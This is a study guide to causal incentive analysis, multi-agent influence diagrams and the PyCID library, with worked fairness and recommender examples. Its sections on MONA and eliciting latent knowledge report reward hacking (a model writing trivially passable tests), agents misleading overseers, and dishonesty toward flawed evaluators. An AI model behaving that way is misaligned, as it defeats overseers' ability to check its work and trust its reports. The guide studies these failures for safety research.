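We begin with the two observations. High school is requisite, because the path high school → education → grade → accuracy stays open when we know the prediction and the applicant's gender. Gender is not. Knowing the prediction opens a collider between gender and high school, but the path stops there because we also know the high school. The minimal reduction therefore loses the arrow from gender to the prediction, and the tests give these results:

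| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gender | no | no | no | no |
| High school | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Education | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grade | yes | no | yes | no |

The response incentive on race is the worrying result. Race is not an input to the model, but it affects which high school an applicant attends, and the model needs that information to predict accurately. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive exists exactly when every optimal predictor is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing an applicant's race would sometimes change the prediction.

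In a made-up example, students from North High always get a grade of 80 and students from South High always get 60. There are two racial groups of equal size, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other go to North. A model given each student's school predicts every grade perfectly. But some of the students at North would have gone to South if their race had been different, and the model would then have predicted 60 for them.

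The paper's fix is to remove the high school from the model's inputs. This eliminates the only directed path from race to the prediction in the minimal reduction, so the response incentive disappears. In the invented case, the strategy with the lowest average squared error is then to predict 70 for everyone, which raises that error from 0 to 100.

Under the redesign, race also has value of information, which it didn't have before. A model given race as an input would predict 76 for one group and 64 for the other, and its average squared error would fall from 100 to 64. The university should therefore watch for other inputs that reveal race, such as a home address, because an accurate model would use them.

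The original diagram has a path from gender to the prediction but no response incentive for gender. A model could treat men and women differently, perhaps because of a coincidence in its training data, but this would not improve its performance. The criterion distinguishes unfairness that training rewards from unfairness that is only possible.

An incentive to respond to race or gender is not necessarily unfair. Carey describes a case at Berkeley, where women were more likely than men to be rejected but often applied to departments that were harder to get into. Silvia Chiappa, who studies fairness in machine learning, argues that the college was not unfair if the difference came from applicants' free choice of department. An analyst who agrees has to decide which causal paths are acceptable before deciding which to remove. In other cases, designers want a response incentive. For example,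 a system should respond to its shutdown button.

### A recommender that gains from changing opinions

The second example is the content recommender from the first section, with the arrows O → M, O → I, M → P, P → I, I → C and P → C. The only observation is the algorithm's model of the user (M), and it is requisite, so the minimal reduction is the same as the original graph. Original opinions (O), the model and influenced opinions (I) all have a directed path to clicks (C), so all three could have value of control. But the algorithm can't affect the user's original opinions or the model it has already built. Only influenced opinions and clicks themselves lie on a directed path from posts to clicks (P → I → C), so only these two could have an instrumental control incentive.

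We can compute this incentive with the click rates from the first section. Engaged users click on 80% of political posts and 20% of other posts, while unengaged users click on 40% of political posts and 60% of other posts. Suppose that a political post turns an unengaged user into an engaged one before she decides whether to click. When the algorithm's input shows that she is unengaged, the expected number of clicks is 0.8 for a political post and 0.6 for another post, so the algorithm shows her the political one.

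If the algorithm showed her the political post but she had the opinions she would have had after seeing the other post, she would still be unengaged, and her click rate would be 40%. Since this differs from 80%, there is an instrumental control incentive on her opinions. In this case the incentive also determines which post the algorithm shows. If posts did not affect opinions, it would show her the other post, because 60% is more than 40%.

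Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of for real clicks. This change removes the arrow I → C, and the reward depends only on M and P. The next table shows each test's result before and after the change.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
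|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions (O) | yes, then no | yes in both | yes in both | no in both |
| Model of the user (M) | yes in both | yes in both | yes in both | no in both |
| Influenced opinions (I) | does not apply | no in both | yes, then no | yes, then no |

In the numerical example, the predicted click rates for the unengaged user are 40% for the political post and 60% for the other, so the algorithm now shows her the other post. It still responds to her interests, as its designers wanted.

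The predictions must be about the original user. If engineers train the click model on people who have already read a long series of recommendations, its predictions will include the effect of those recommendations, and the incentive will return. The paper suggests training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw that post on its own. In the thesis, Carey's redesign instead rewards the system for the clicks the user would give if she had seen inert posts that had not changed her opinions. Nobody can observe those clicks, because the real user has seen the real posts. Estimating them requires assumptions that experiments can't fully check, as with the click counterfactual in the first section. Carey cites one sufficient set of assumptions, under which a system can infer a user's opinions from gradual changes in behaviour.

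The redesigned algorithm could still change opinions by accident, even with a perfect predictor. Suppose unengaged users clicked on 70% of political posts instead of 40%. The algorithm would then show them political posts, because 0.7 is more than 0.6, and the posts would still turn them into engaged users. Carey calls this an impact incentive. Such an incentive is possible whenever the decision has a directed path to the variable and a directed path to a utility, even if the variable has no path to the utility.

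To prevent such side effects, designers can penalize any change in the user's opinions. The penalty adds an arrow from opinions to the reward, which may create an instrumental control incentive on opinions, because the algorithm now gets more reward by keeping them as they were. An instrumental control incentive is not always a sign of danger, so the analyst still has to check which way the system would push.

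### What a positive result proves

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. A test is sound if any incentive it rules out is absent from every model with that graph, so a negative result is a guarantee, provided that the graph is right and the agent is optimal. A test is complete if it rules out every incentive that the graph alone can rule out, so a positive result means only that at least one model with that graph has the incentive. For example, the visible coin has an arrow to the utility, so it passes the test for value of control, but its value of control in that game is 0.

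The proof for instrumental control incentives is short enough to memorize. For soundness, suppose no directed path runs from D to U through X. Then either D has no directed path to X, so changing the decision leaves X unchanged, or X has no directed path to U, so changing X leaves the utility unchanged. In both cases U(X(d)) = U, so there is no incentive.

To prove completeness, suppose there is such a path. We need one model in which the incentive exists. Let D be 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The agent's best choice is D = 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under D = 0, the utility would be 0, so the incentive exists in this model.

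Completeness is harder to prove for value of information. If X and U are not d-separated, they are dependent in some model, but seeing X may still not help. In the earlier example with a utility of S + D, the utility depends on S, but the agent should choose D = 1 whatever the value of S. The proof therefore has to construct a model in which the observation changes the best decision. An attempted proof from 1999 used a test that counted the observation being tested among the known variables. Taken literally, that test would wrongly classify the high school in the grade predictor as useless. Beginners can make the same mistake, and writing out the set of known variables each time helps avoid it.

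### Where the models fail

The tests are only as reliable as the graph they are applied to. Carey illustrates this with two models of the same situation. In both, D is 0 or 1 and W always equals D. In the first, the utility is W + D, so there is an arrow from W to U. In the second, the utility is 2D and there is no such arrow. The two models predict the same data whatever strategy the agent uses, but only the first has an instrumental control incentive on W. The optimal decision in both is D = 1, with a utility of 2. If D stayed at 1 but W took the value it would have had under D = 0, the utility would fall to 1 in the first model and stay at 2 in the second. We can't find out which model is right just by observing the agent. Someone has to set W independently of D, or know how the system works.

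The result can also depend on which part of a system we call the agent. Carey's example is a program that uses Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the agent and its utility is the reward, there is a path from its action through the next state to the reward, so it could have an incentive to control the next state. But we could also call only the part that picks the highest estimate the agent. Its utility is then the estimate, which depends on the current state and the action, so the next state is a side effect. The program is the same in both diagrams and could do the same harm, so an analyst who gets a reassuring result should redraw the diagram with a different agent and test it again.

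In the final chapter of the thesis, Carey asks why so few researchers have used these ideas in experiments. One reason is that the methods require so much knowledge. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, engineers need either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or a model of how users' preferences would have developed naturally. Most leading AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and data about users is expensive. Richens and Everitt's theorem, mentioned in the first section, gives some hope that very capable systems learn causal structure anyway. But real systems don't adapt to every change, and whatever they have learned may be spread across millions of weights.

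Carey's other main worry is that safety often depends on how one variable responds to another, not only on whether it responds. For example, a system that shut down only when told to keep running would respond to its instructions, but in the wrong way. The size of an incentive is also hard to measure, because the definitions compare what happened with what would have happened in the same case, and no experiment can show both. Carey recommends starting from a safety problem, such as getting a system to shut down, and using the criteria where they help, instead of looking for places to apply them.

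This advice also suits newcomers. A reader who knows d-separation can learn the criteria in an afternoon, but they answer a narrow question about a graph that someone else has to justify. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to build incentives into personal AI assistants, similarly describes the 2021 analysis as showing what an agent has an incentive to do once we have the causal graph.

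### A first reading test: the theorem in *MONA*

A good way to test one's understanding of the criteria is to read a paper that uses one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way that its designers would not want if they understood it. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that were trivial to pass. The paper's alternative method, also called MONA, rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, but not for what actually happens later. The model trained this way earned less reward in training but wrote much better code, as measured by a separate set of high-quality tests.

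Theorem 3.1 identifies the variables the system has an incentive to control when it takes an action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these are all the states and rewards from that step to the end of the episode. With MONA, they are only the state the action produces, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

The reader should try to prove this before looking at the appendix. Let a₁ be the choice of tests, s₁ the resulting tests, s₂ the state after the model has written its code, and r₂ the reward for passing the tests. In ordinary reinforcement learning, r₂ is part of the utility, and the graph contains the directed path

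a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → r₂.

The reward r₂ and everything between a₁ and r₂ are on a directed path from the decision to a utility, so they pass the test for an instrumental control incentive. The same is true of any later step. With MONA, the only utilities for a₁ are the immediate reward and the approval, and both depend on s₁. The later reward r₂ still exists, but it isn't a utility for this decision and has no arrow to one. No directed path from a₁ to a utility goes through s₂ or r₂, so neither passes the test.

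Readers who understand the four criteria should notice two imprecise statements in the paper. According to the theorem, the agent has these incentives, but the criterion shows only that it could have them in some model with that graph. In the main text's explanation, a control incentive is the ability to get more utility by controlling a variable directly, which is closer to value of control. By that account, an agent would have an incentive to control states that came before its action, even though it can no longer affect them. The notation may also confuse readers, because sᵢ is the state in which the agent chooses its action in the paper's equations, but the state that the action produces in the diagram.

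The theorem does not remove every risk. Approval is still a utility, so the system could have an incentive to mislead the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that removing the incentive does not guarantee the behaviour will stop, even with perfect optimisation. For example, a system might write overly simple tests because they happen to earn a high immediate score, and then exploit them at the next step.

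### A harder test: eliciting latent knowledge

The first section uses the 2026 paper by Friedl and colleagues as the standard for task 8, and none of that paper's theorems use any of the four criteria. A reader who has learned only the 2021 paper can read the diagrams but will still have several ideas to learn.

The main idea is that there are two models, one of the real environment and one of what the agent believes about it. An answer is truthful if it matches the first and honest if it matches the agent's best guess under the second. Friedl and colleagues compare this to a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. If good linesmen make a rare mistake and he repeats it, he is honest but not truthful. The same is true if he overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes, but in this case his model is wrong. The four criteria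 use only one model, so they cannot represent this difference.

The paper also defines an agent as a rule that gives a strategy for every possible distribution shift, rather than as a single strategy. An agent is robustly capable if its strategy is optimal after every shift. One theorem shows that every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the person checking the answers makes mistakes the agent can learn to predict.

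Suppose a weather reporter infers from a report that there is a 70% chance the sun was shining. The evaluator relies on a faulty rule and will say "cloudy" 90% of the time after a report like this. The reward is 1 for agreeing with the evaluator and 0 otherwise. The honest answer, "sunny", gets an average reward of 0.1 and "cloudy" gets 0.9, so the optimal agent says "cloudy". The proof combines this idea with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which it uses to show that the agent does believe it was sunny.

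That theorem applies only to "unmediated decisions", in which no variable lies between the decision and the utility. The recommender does not qualify, because posts affect clicks partly through opinions. Any variable between the decision and the utility would pass the test for an instrumental control incentive, so the theorem, which is about honesty, excludes exactly the cases where the control criterion is most useful. A reader who can explain this exclusion has understood both papers fairly well.

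The paper's treatment of generalisation also shows that the criteria depend on the agent maximising the utility in the diagram. It may not do so. The code-checking system in the first section, for example, could have learned to copy the engineer's judgements instead of reporting the truth. Friedl and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. Suppose engineers reward a recommender for predicted clicks, but predicted and real clicks favour the same posts throughout training. The diagram has no instrumental control incentive on opinions, but the recommender may have learned to pursue real clicks. It would then have a reason to change opinions whenever doing so would increase real clicks.

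## Where can causal models and game theory be learned together?

The four incentive criteria apply to one agent with one decision. For several agents, a machine learning researcher needs to read the first five pages of a 2001 paper on multi-agent influence diagrams and about 12 pages of Hammond and colleagues' *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. Neither paper has exercises, but redoing the small examples in both by hand is enough to learn task 6 (finding which decisions depend on which).

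### What each set of textbooks leaves out

The job market from the first section, in which a firm's hiring system sees a worker's education but not their temperament, shows the gap. In the version that Hammond and colleagues use, the worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm's payoffs are:

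| | Hires | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Hard worker | 3 | −1 |
| Lazy worker | −2 | 0 |

Suppose a government sends everyone to university. An ordinary intervention on education would leave the rest of the model unchanged, including the firm's hiring rule. This is correct if the firm doesn't know about the policy, but a firm that does know may change its rule, because a degree is no longer evidence of temperament. Causality books usually assume that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, which is false when an agent responds to the change.

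Game theory books have the opposite problem. They teach how to solve the new game in which everyone goes to university, but they don't include the do-operator, so they don't explain how to work out what happens when the firm keeps the rule it chose for the old game.

A causal game fills both gaps. It is a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) whose arrows represent causal relationships, so it becomes a causal Bayesian network once every agent has a strategy.

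### Testing whether one decision depends on another

The test for task 6, outlined in the first section, is called s-reachability. Koller and Milch (2001) describe it in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. To test whether an agent's best choice at decision D can depend on the strategy at decision D′, we add a new parent to D′ and check whether the new parent is d-separated from the agent's utilities downstream of D, given D and everything the agent observes at D. If it is not, D′ is s-reachable from D, and the agent may need to know the strategy at D′ to choose best at D.

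Let T be the worker's temperament, E their education, H the hiring decision, and W and F the utilities of the worker and the firm. The arrows are T → E, E → H, T → W, E → W, H → W, T → F and H → F. To test whether the firm needs to know the worker's strategy, we add a parent S to E. The hiring system has access to E and H but not T. Since E is a collider, observing it opens the path S → E ← T → F, so the firm needs to know the strategy. To test whether the worker needs to know the hiring rule, we make S a parent of H instead. The worker knows T and E, and neither blocks S → H → W, so the worker needs to know the rule.

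A game's relevance graph has one node for each decision, and an arrow from D′ to D if D′ is s-reachable from D. In the job market, arrows run both ways between education and hiring, so we have to solve the two decisions together.

Now suppose only the degree matters for the job. We replace T → F with E → F and test the hiring decision again. The path S → E → F is blocked at E, and the path through temperament now reaches only the worker's utility. The firm no longer needs to know who goes to university or why. The relevance graph keeps only the arrow from hiring to education, so we can solve the hiring decision before the worker's.

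In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner's sentence depends on both choices, and neither sees the other's choice. If we add S to the second prisoner's decision, the path from S through that decision to the first prisoner's sentence is open. The same is true the other way round, so the relevance graph has arrows in both directions. Yet neither prisoner needs to know the other's strategy, because each should confess whatever the other does. Koller and Milch prove that the test is sound and complete in the same sense as the incentive criteria, so a positive result shows only that the dependence exists in some game with that graph. The game in which two taxis choose hotels at the same time has the same graph, and there each taxi's best choice does depend on the other's strategy.

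Simultaneous moves don't always produce a loop. If the first prisoner's sentence depended only on his own choice, he could ignore the second prisoner, and only one arrow would remain.

Hidden information doesn't always produce a loop either. In Koller and Milch's main example, Alice is deciding whether to build a patio. She wants it to have a sea view, but her neighbour Bob's tree is in the way. She can poison the tree. Bob sees only whether the tree looks sick, and can call a tree doctor. Alice then sees whether the doctor came, but not the tree's condition, and decides whether to build.

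Bob doesn't need to know Alice's strategy, because once he knows the tree is sick, its chances don't depend on whether she poisoned it. Alice does need to know Bob's strategy when she decides about the patio, because a doctor's visit is evidence about the tree only if she knows when Bob would call a doctor. We can therefore solve Bob's decision first, then the patio, then the poison, even though neither neighbour can see everything the other does.

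When the relevance graph has loops, we group the decisions that depend on one another, directly or through others, and solve each group as a small game, starting with groups that depend on no others. Koller and Milch tried this on a game in which landowners along a new road choose what to build. Each owner's decision depends on those for the plot across the road and the next plot along the road, so each group contains the decisions for two facing plots. The game tree has 6,561 end points with four owners and about 10^32 with 34. Their program found an equilibrium for the 34-owner game in an hour and 21 minutes.

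The test also works on two decisions by the same agent. The forgetful agent from Koller and Friedman's chapter, which goes left or right twice without remembering its first choice, has a loop between its two decisions. Hammond and colleagues say that an agent with no such loop has sufficient recall. If every agent has sufficient recall, the game always has an equilibrium in which players randomise separately at each decision, but otherwise it may not have one.

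Readers who use more than one paper should check which way the arrows in a relevance graph point. In the 2001 paper, they run from a decision to the decisions it depends on, while in the 2023 paper and the description above, they run the other way.

### Why a diagram can have more subgames than a game tree

A subgame must contain everything that follows its starting point, and it can't split an information set (a group of points that a player can't tell apart). In the job market example, the hiring system can't distinguish a hard-working graduate from a lazy one, so both cases are in one information set. Any part of the tree that begins after the worker's choice would split that set, so the tree has no subgame smaller than the whole game.

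Fixing the variables outside part of a diagram gives a subgame if that part meets two conditions. For every decision in it, the part must contain each variable whose strategy or probabilities could affect the best choice there. It must also contain any variable that lies on a directed path between two of its members.

The original job market still can't be divided into smaller parts, because its two decisions depend on each other, but the version in which only the degree matters can. Hammond and colleagues find three smaller parts in the diagram of this version. The smallest contains only the hiring decision and the firm's utility, with one subgame for graduates and one for everyone else. The corresponding tree still has no smaller parts, because it keeps the branches for temperament even though the firm no longer cares about it.

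The extra subgames can rule out bad equilibria. Suppose the firm now gets an invented payoff of 3 for hiring a graduate, −1 for rejecting one, −2 for hiring anyone else and 0 for rejecting them. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm rejects everybody and nobody goes to university. Workers have no reason to get a degree that won't get them hired, and the firm never meets a graduate, so its rule of rejecting graduates doesn't lower its payoff. But if a graduate did apply, the firm would lose 1 by rejecting them when it could gain 3 by hiring them.

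This is a non-credible threat like the second taxi's, and the diagram's subgame for graduates rules it out. In the remaining equilibrium, the firm hires only graduates and everyone goes to university. Both equilibria are subgame-perfect in the tree, because it has no smaller subgame in which to test the threat. Every subgame in a tree has a counterpart in the diagram, so subgame perfection is at least as strict in the diagram as in the tree.

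### Mechanism nodes

The new parent in the s-reachability test is an example of a mechanism node. Hammond and colleagues add a mechanism node for every variable and call the result a mechanised graph. A decision's mechanism node represents the rule the agent uses to make that decision, and any other variable's mechanism node represents that variable's probabilities given its parents.

They then add arrows between mechanism nodes to show what each agent takes into account when it chooses a rule. The hiring rule depends on the worker's rule, the share of workers who are hard-working and the firm's own payoffs. It doesn't depend directly on the worker's payoffs, because once the firm knows what workers do, their reasons don't affect its choice. Unlike the arrows in the original diagram, these arrows can form loops, because two agents' rules can depend on each other. A loop may have several solutions,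 which correspond to the game's different equilibria.

With mechanism nodes, we can represent two kinds of intervention on the worker's education:

- A post-policy intervention happens after the agents have chosen their rules, or without their knowledge. We set E itself and cut the arrows into it. The hiring rule stays as it was.
- A pre-policy intervention is one the agents know about when they choose. We set the mechanism node of E, and the change reaches the hiring rule through the arrows between mechanism nodes.

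We compute a post-policy intervention by solving the original game and then changing it, and a pre-policy intervention by changing the game before solving it.

The job market has three kinds of equilibrium. For each, the next table shows the worker's average payoff without intervention, if someone secretly sends every worker to university, and if someone secretly sends a randomly chosen half of them.

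| Equilibrium | No intervention | All sent, secretly | Secret lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes, and the firm hires them all | 5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | 1.75 to 4.25 |
| Half the hard workers go and no lazy ones; the firm hires all graduates and 80% of the rest | 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Everyone goes, and the firm hires them all | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 to 3.25 |

The ranges appear because a firm that never meets a certain kind of applicant can have almost any rule for hiring them. In the first equilibrium the firm never sees a graduate, so it might hire graduates with any probability q. A worker sent to university then gets 5q − 1.5 on average, since the average cost of university is 1.5. The paper lists only the two ends of this range, −1.5 and 3.5.

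If the firm knows about the lottery, there is only one equilibrium. Chance alone decides who gets a degree, so every applicant, with or without one, is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. Hiring an applicant gives the firm an average payoff of (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 and rejecting one gives it −0.5, so it hires everybody. The worker gets 5 for the job and loses 1.5 half the time, for an average of 4.25. Compared with the second equilibrium, telling the firm about the lottery therefore raises the worker's payoff from 3.75 to 4.25.

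Whether an intervention is post-policy depends on whether the agent can adapt its rule to it, which isn't always the same as whether the intervention is public. If engineers trained the hiring system before the lottery began and never retrain it, the lottery is a post-policy intervention for that system, even if it was widely publicized.

Computing a counterfactual takes the same three steps as in a structural causal model. For example, one could ask what payoff a worker who didn't go to university in the second equilibrium would have received if they had gone and the hiring rule had stayed the same.

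1. Update the noise. Half the hard workers and all the lazy ones stay away, so the chance that this worker is hard-working is 1/3.
2. Set education to "university".
3. Predict. The firm hires all graduates, so a hard worker gets 4 and a lazy one gets 3, for an average of 10/3, or about 3.33.

The 2023 paper gives only one answer to this question, 3.5. This is the average for a worker picked at random, so the calculation leaves out the first step. The paper also omits the answers from the first equilibrium, which again range from −1.5 to 3.5. Readers should do this calculation themselves before looking at the printed answer.

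If the agents could have adapted to the hypothetical change, we also have to decide how much of the actual equilibrium carries over to the changed game. Hammond and colleagues solve that game from scratch and describe a more careful alternative in an appendix. Most beginners can leave this until they need it.

### How the sources compare as teaching material

The 2001 paper by Koller and Milch is the best place to learn the test. Its first five pages cover MAIDs, s-reachability and relevance graphs, and the rest is mostly proofs and the solution algorithm. It assumes that readers know Bayesian networks and game trees. One figure shows five small diagrams with their relevance graphs underneath, so readers can cover the bottom row and work out each graph as an exercise. One of the five is a card game that has the same hidden common cause as the job market. Newcomers can skip the 41-page journal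 version, which has the same title (Koller and Milch, 2003).

Neither version covers interventions, for which the 2023 paper is the main source. It is about 50 pages long with its appendices and begins with a list of more than 40 symbols. For this material, readers need only the pages on MAIDs in section 2, all of section 3, section 4 up to the end of interventions, and section 5 from subgames to subgame-perfect equilibrium. Most of the paper uses the same job-market example, so readers don't have to learn a new one for each concept. The paper also includes a case study of a ban on charging existing home-insurance customers more than new ones, which is a pre-policy intervention because insurers hear about it before they set their prices. Readers can skip *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) because the 2023 paper includes its results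 on subgames.

James Fox, a lead author of both papers, covers the same ground more slowly in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024). The thesis is about 155 pages long, excluding references. Its background chapter covers in 18 pages what the 2023 paper reviews in about six, and explains d-separation with Pearl's example of a sprinkler, rain and a slippery pavement. Someone who finds the paper too dense could read chapters 2 and 3 and the opening parts of chapters 4 and 6, about 50 pages in all. Chapter 5, on agents that forget, is useful for studying teams with poor communication or policies without memory.

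*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* is the easiest of these sources to start with, because it defines everything from the beginning in 29 pages. Vonk and colleagues tell one deterrence story in eight versions, from a simple table of payoffs to a causal game. One version shows how observing differs from intervening in a game. A defender sends an explicit threat only when it is strong, and the adversary attacks only when the defender is weak. If we observe an explicit threat, the defender must be strong, so its expected utility is 1. If allies force the defender to send one, it is as likely to be weak as strong, so its expected utility is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0.

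Vonk and colleagues leave out s-reachability, pre-policy interventions and counterfactuals, and refer readers to the 2023 paper for subgames in diagrams. Their paper is a good overview for someone who has read neither a causality book nor a game theory book, but it doesn't teach task 6. It also covers games in which the players disagree about what causes what, a topic the others don't emphasise.

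| Source | Length | Part needed | Assumes | Worked examples | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koller and Milch, 2001 | 9 pages | 5 pages | Bayesian networks, game trees | two stories, five small diagrams | 6 |
| Hammond and colleagues, 2023 | about 50 pages | about 12 pages | graphical models, game theory | job market, robots, insurance | 6, part of 8 |
| Fox's thesis | about 155 pages | about 50 pages | probability | job market, sprinkler | 6, part of 8 |
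| Vonk and colleagues | 29 pages | all | very little | eight versions of one story | part of 5 |

A reader who can already do the d-separation and game theory tasks could probably finish the 17 pages and redo the examples in a weekend, though this is a guess.

### What 2026 work adds, and who can skip all this

Newer work extends these models in ways that most beginners don't need yet. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* adds three features to the single-agent version of a causal game. The options at a decision can depend on earlier events, as when a saver can't spend more than she has. Models can have open inputs, which let a researcher join two models or solve one piece at a time. Decisions can also recur indefinitely, with a variable discount on later rewards. The framework can also represent how an agent forms its memories, instead of assuming that it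 draws the best possible conclusions from what it has seen. The paper will appeal to researchers who model long-running systems with limited memory, but it covers only one agent and leaves games to future work.

Researchers who study a single system in training can skip nearly all of this part of the subject. The recommender, the grade predictor and the *MONA* experiments each have one agent, and the people around it appear as chance variables. Hammond and colleagues note that, for a single agent with sufficient recall, intervening on a variable directly is essentially the same as intervening on its mechanism.

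Causal models and game theory are needed together when another agent adapts to the system. That agent could be an overseer who changes how they check answers after learning how a model was trained, or a rival company's pricing algorithm. An analyst who draws either one as a chance variable assumes it will keep behaving as before, and will mispredict the effect of any announced change if it adapts.

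## What can the software do, and what does it teach?

PyCID is the obvious tool for task 7, checking a result in code, because no other library in this comparison has ready-made tests for the four incentive criteria. It also solves small games. But its latest release, 0.8.2, dates from September 2023, and some of the code printed in the 2021 paper needs changing before it will run. A newcomer should try PyCID's notebooks first and, if the library won't install, use pgmpy or NetworkX, the two libraries it builds on.

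### What PyCID contains

PyCID lets users build three main kinds of model. A `CausalBayesianNetwork` has no decisions, and PyCID can compute its probabilities, averages and the effects of interventions. A `CID` adds decision and utility nodes for one agent, and PyCID can find that agent's best strategy. A `MACID` divides those nodes among several agents, and PyCID can find Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria.

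To create a diagram, the user lists its arrows and names the decision and utility nodes. Every other node becomes a chance node. The incentive tests require only the arrows. To calculate utilities, the user must also supply probabilities, usually as short Python functions.

Fox and colleagues provide four tutorial notebooks, which open in Google Colab and run in a browser with nothing to install:

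| Notebook | What it covers | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CBN tutorial | building a causal network and asking simple questions about it | part of 2 |
| CID tutorial | adding a decision and a utility, finding the best strategy | part of 3 |
| MACID tutorial | several agents, subgames, Nash equilibria | 5, part of 6 |
| Incentive Analysis tutorial | the incentive tests | 4 |

All four are also practice for task 7. An evening is probably enough for the set, though this is a guess.

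### A session with the recommender

The program below uses the current syntax. It has the recommender's six arrows and the click rates from the first section, and it keeps the assumption that a political post makes an unengaged user engaged. The value 1 means "engaged" or "political", and 0 means the opposite.

```python
import pycid

rec = pycid.CID(
    [("O", "M"), ("M", "P"), ("O", "I"),
     ("P", "I"), ("P", "C"), ("I", "C")],
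    decisions=["P"],
    utilities=["C"],
)

rates = {(1, 1): 0.8, (1, 0): 0.2, (0, 1): 0.4, (0, 0): 0.6}
rec.add_cpds(
    O=pycid.discrete_uniform([0, 1]),
    M=lambda O: O,
    P=[0, 1],
    I=lambda O, P: max(O, P),
    C=lambda I, P: rates[(I, P)],
)

best = rec.solve()["P"]
rec.add_cpds(best)
rec.expected_utility(context={}, intervention={})

pycid.admits_voi_list(rec, "P")   # value of information
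pycid.admits_ri_list(rec, "P")    # response incentive
pycid.admits_voc_list(rec)        # value of control
pycid.admits_ici_list(rec, "P")   # instrumental control incentive
```

The utility is the probability of a click instead of the click itself, which keeps the code short and doesn't change the average. Calculated by hand, the best strategy is to show everyone a political post, which gives an expected utility of 0.8, so `solve` should return that strategy.

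The first two lists should each contain O and M. For the other two tests, Fox and colleagues report that O, M, I and C could have value of control, and that I, P and C could have an instrumental control incentive. The reader can ignore P, which is on the last list only because every path that starts from P includes the decision.

The lists show which incentives the graph allows, but this model may not have all of them. M is on the first list, but the function `quantitative_voi` (misspelled in the 2021 paper) should give it a value of 0, because the algorithm shows everyone political posts and has no use for its model of the user. Changing one line to `I=lambda O, P: O` stops posts from affecting opinions. The best strategy is then to match the post to the user, for an average of 0.7. Without M, the algorithm does best by showing everyone political posts, for an average of 0.6, so M is now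 worth 0.1. Readers will learn more by predicting the answer and then making this change than by only running the notebooks.

PyCID has no function for the size of an instrumental control incentive, but in the original model two more calls are enough to find it:

```python
rec.expected_utility(context={"M": 0}, intervention={})
rec.expected_utility(context={"M": 0}, intervention={"I": 0})
```

The first gives 0.8, the click rate for an unengaged user who sees the political post. The second keeps her opinions as they would have been after the other post, and gives 0.4. Both match the earlier hand calculation. We can set I to a single value because an unengaged user who sees the other post always stays unengaged. If some users changed their minds anyway, we would have to average over both values.

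Redesigns are just as quick to test. For the grade predictor, the command `cid.remove_edge('HS', 'P')` removes the model's access to the applicant's high school, which empties the list of response incentives. It is worth running the value of information test again at this point, because race should now appear in its results.

### Solving games in PyCID

The code for a game is almost the same, except that the user assigns each decision and utility to an agent. For the two taxis that choose one after the other, PyCID finds the three pure equilibria that we found by hand and identifies the one that is subgame-perfect. It also lists the decisions in each subgame of the diagram. One subgame contains only the second taxi's decision, and the other contains both decisions. PyCID is therefore a useful check on task 6 as well as task 5.

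PyCID looks for subgames in the diagram, not in the game tree. In the version of the job market where only the degree affects the firm's payoff, it should therefore reject an equilibrium that a program working from the tree would accept, the one in which nobody goes to university.

Users still have to interpret PyCID's output, and the 2021 paper misinterprets it in one example. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, PyCID correctly returns `True` when checking whether each decision is s-reachable from the other. Fox and colleagues take this to mean that each prisoner would be better off knowing the other's policy before deciding. Knowing it wouldn't help, because each prisoner should confess whatever the other does.

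### Will it install, and will the old code run?

Two updates changed how users write PyCID code. *Recent Releases of pycid*, on the open source data service Ecosyste.ms, reproduces the release notes. Version 0.7 (December 2021) requires a function's arguments to match the names of the parent nodes exactly, whereas older versions used lower case. Version 0.8 (September 2022) added support for equilibria in which players randomise and replaced three methods that found only pure equilibria.

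| Code in the 2021 paper | Current equivalent |
|---|---|
| `Ac=lambda a, p: int(a == p)` | `Ac=lambda A, P: int(A == P)` |
| `macid.get_all_pure_ne()` | `macid.get_ne(solver="enumpure")` |
| `macid.get_all_pure_ne_in_sg(...)` | `macid.get_ne_in_sg(..., solver="enumpure")` |
| `macid.get_all_pure_spe()` | `macid.get_spe(solver="enumpure")` |

People who don't want to change their code can install PyCID 0.2.8, which still uses Fox and colleagues' original syntax. That release requires exactly pgmpy 0.1.13, because later versions caused bugs in PyCID.

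It is less clear which pgmpy version PyCID 0.8.2 needs. No later release note lifts the restriction to pgmpy 0.1.13 or names another version. In 2021, PyCID's classes inherited from pgmpy's `BayesianModel`. According to Safety's *Pgmpy*, a changelog on a software security company's website, pgmpy 1.0.0 removed both that class and its successor, `BayesianNetwork`. PyCID 0.8.2 therefore probably needs a pgmpy version older than 1.0.0, though this is inferred from the two changelogs, not from a reported failure.

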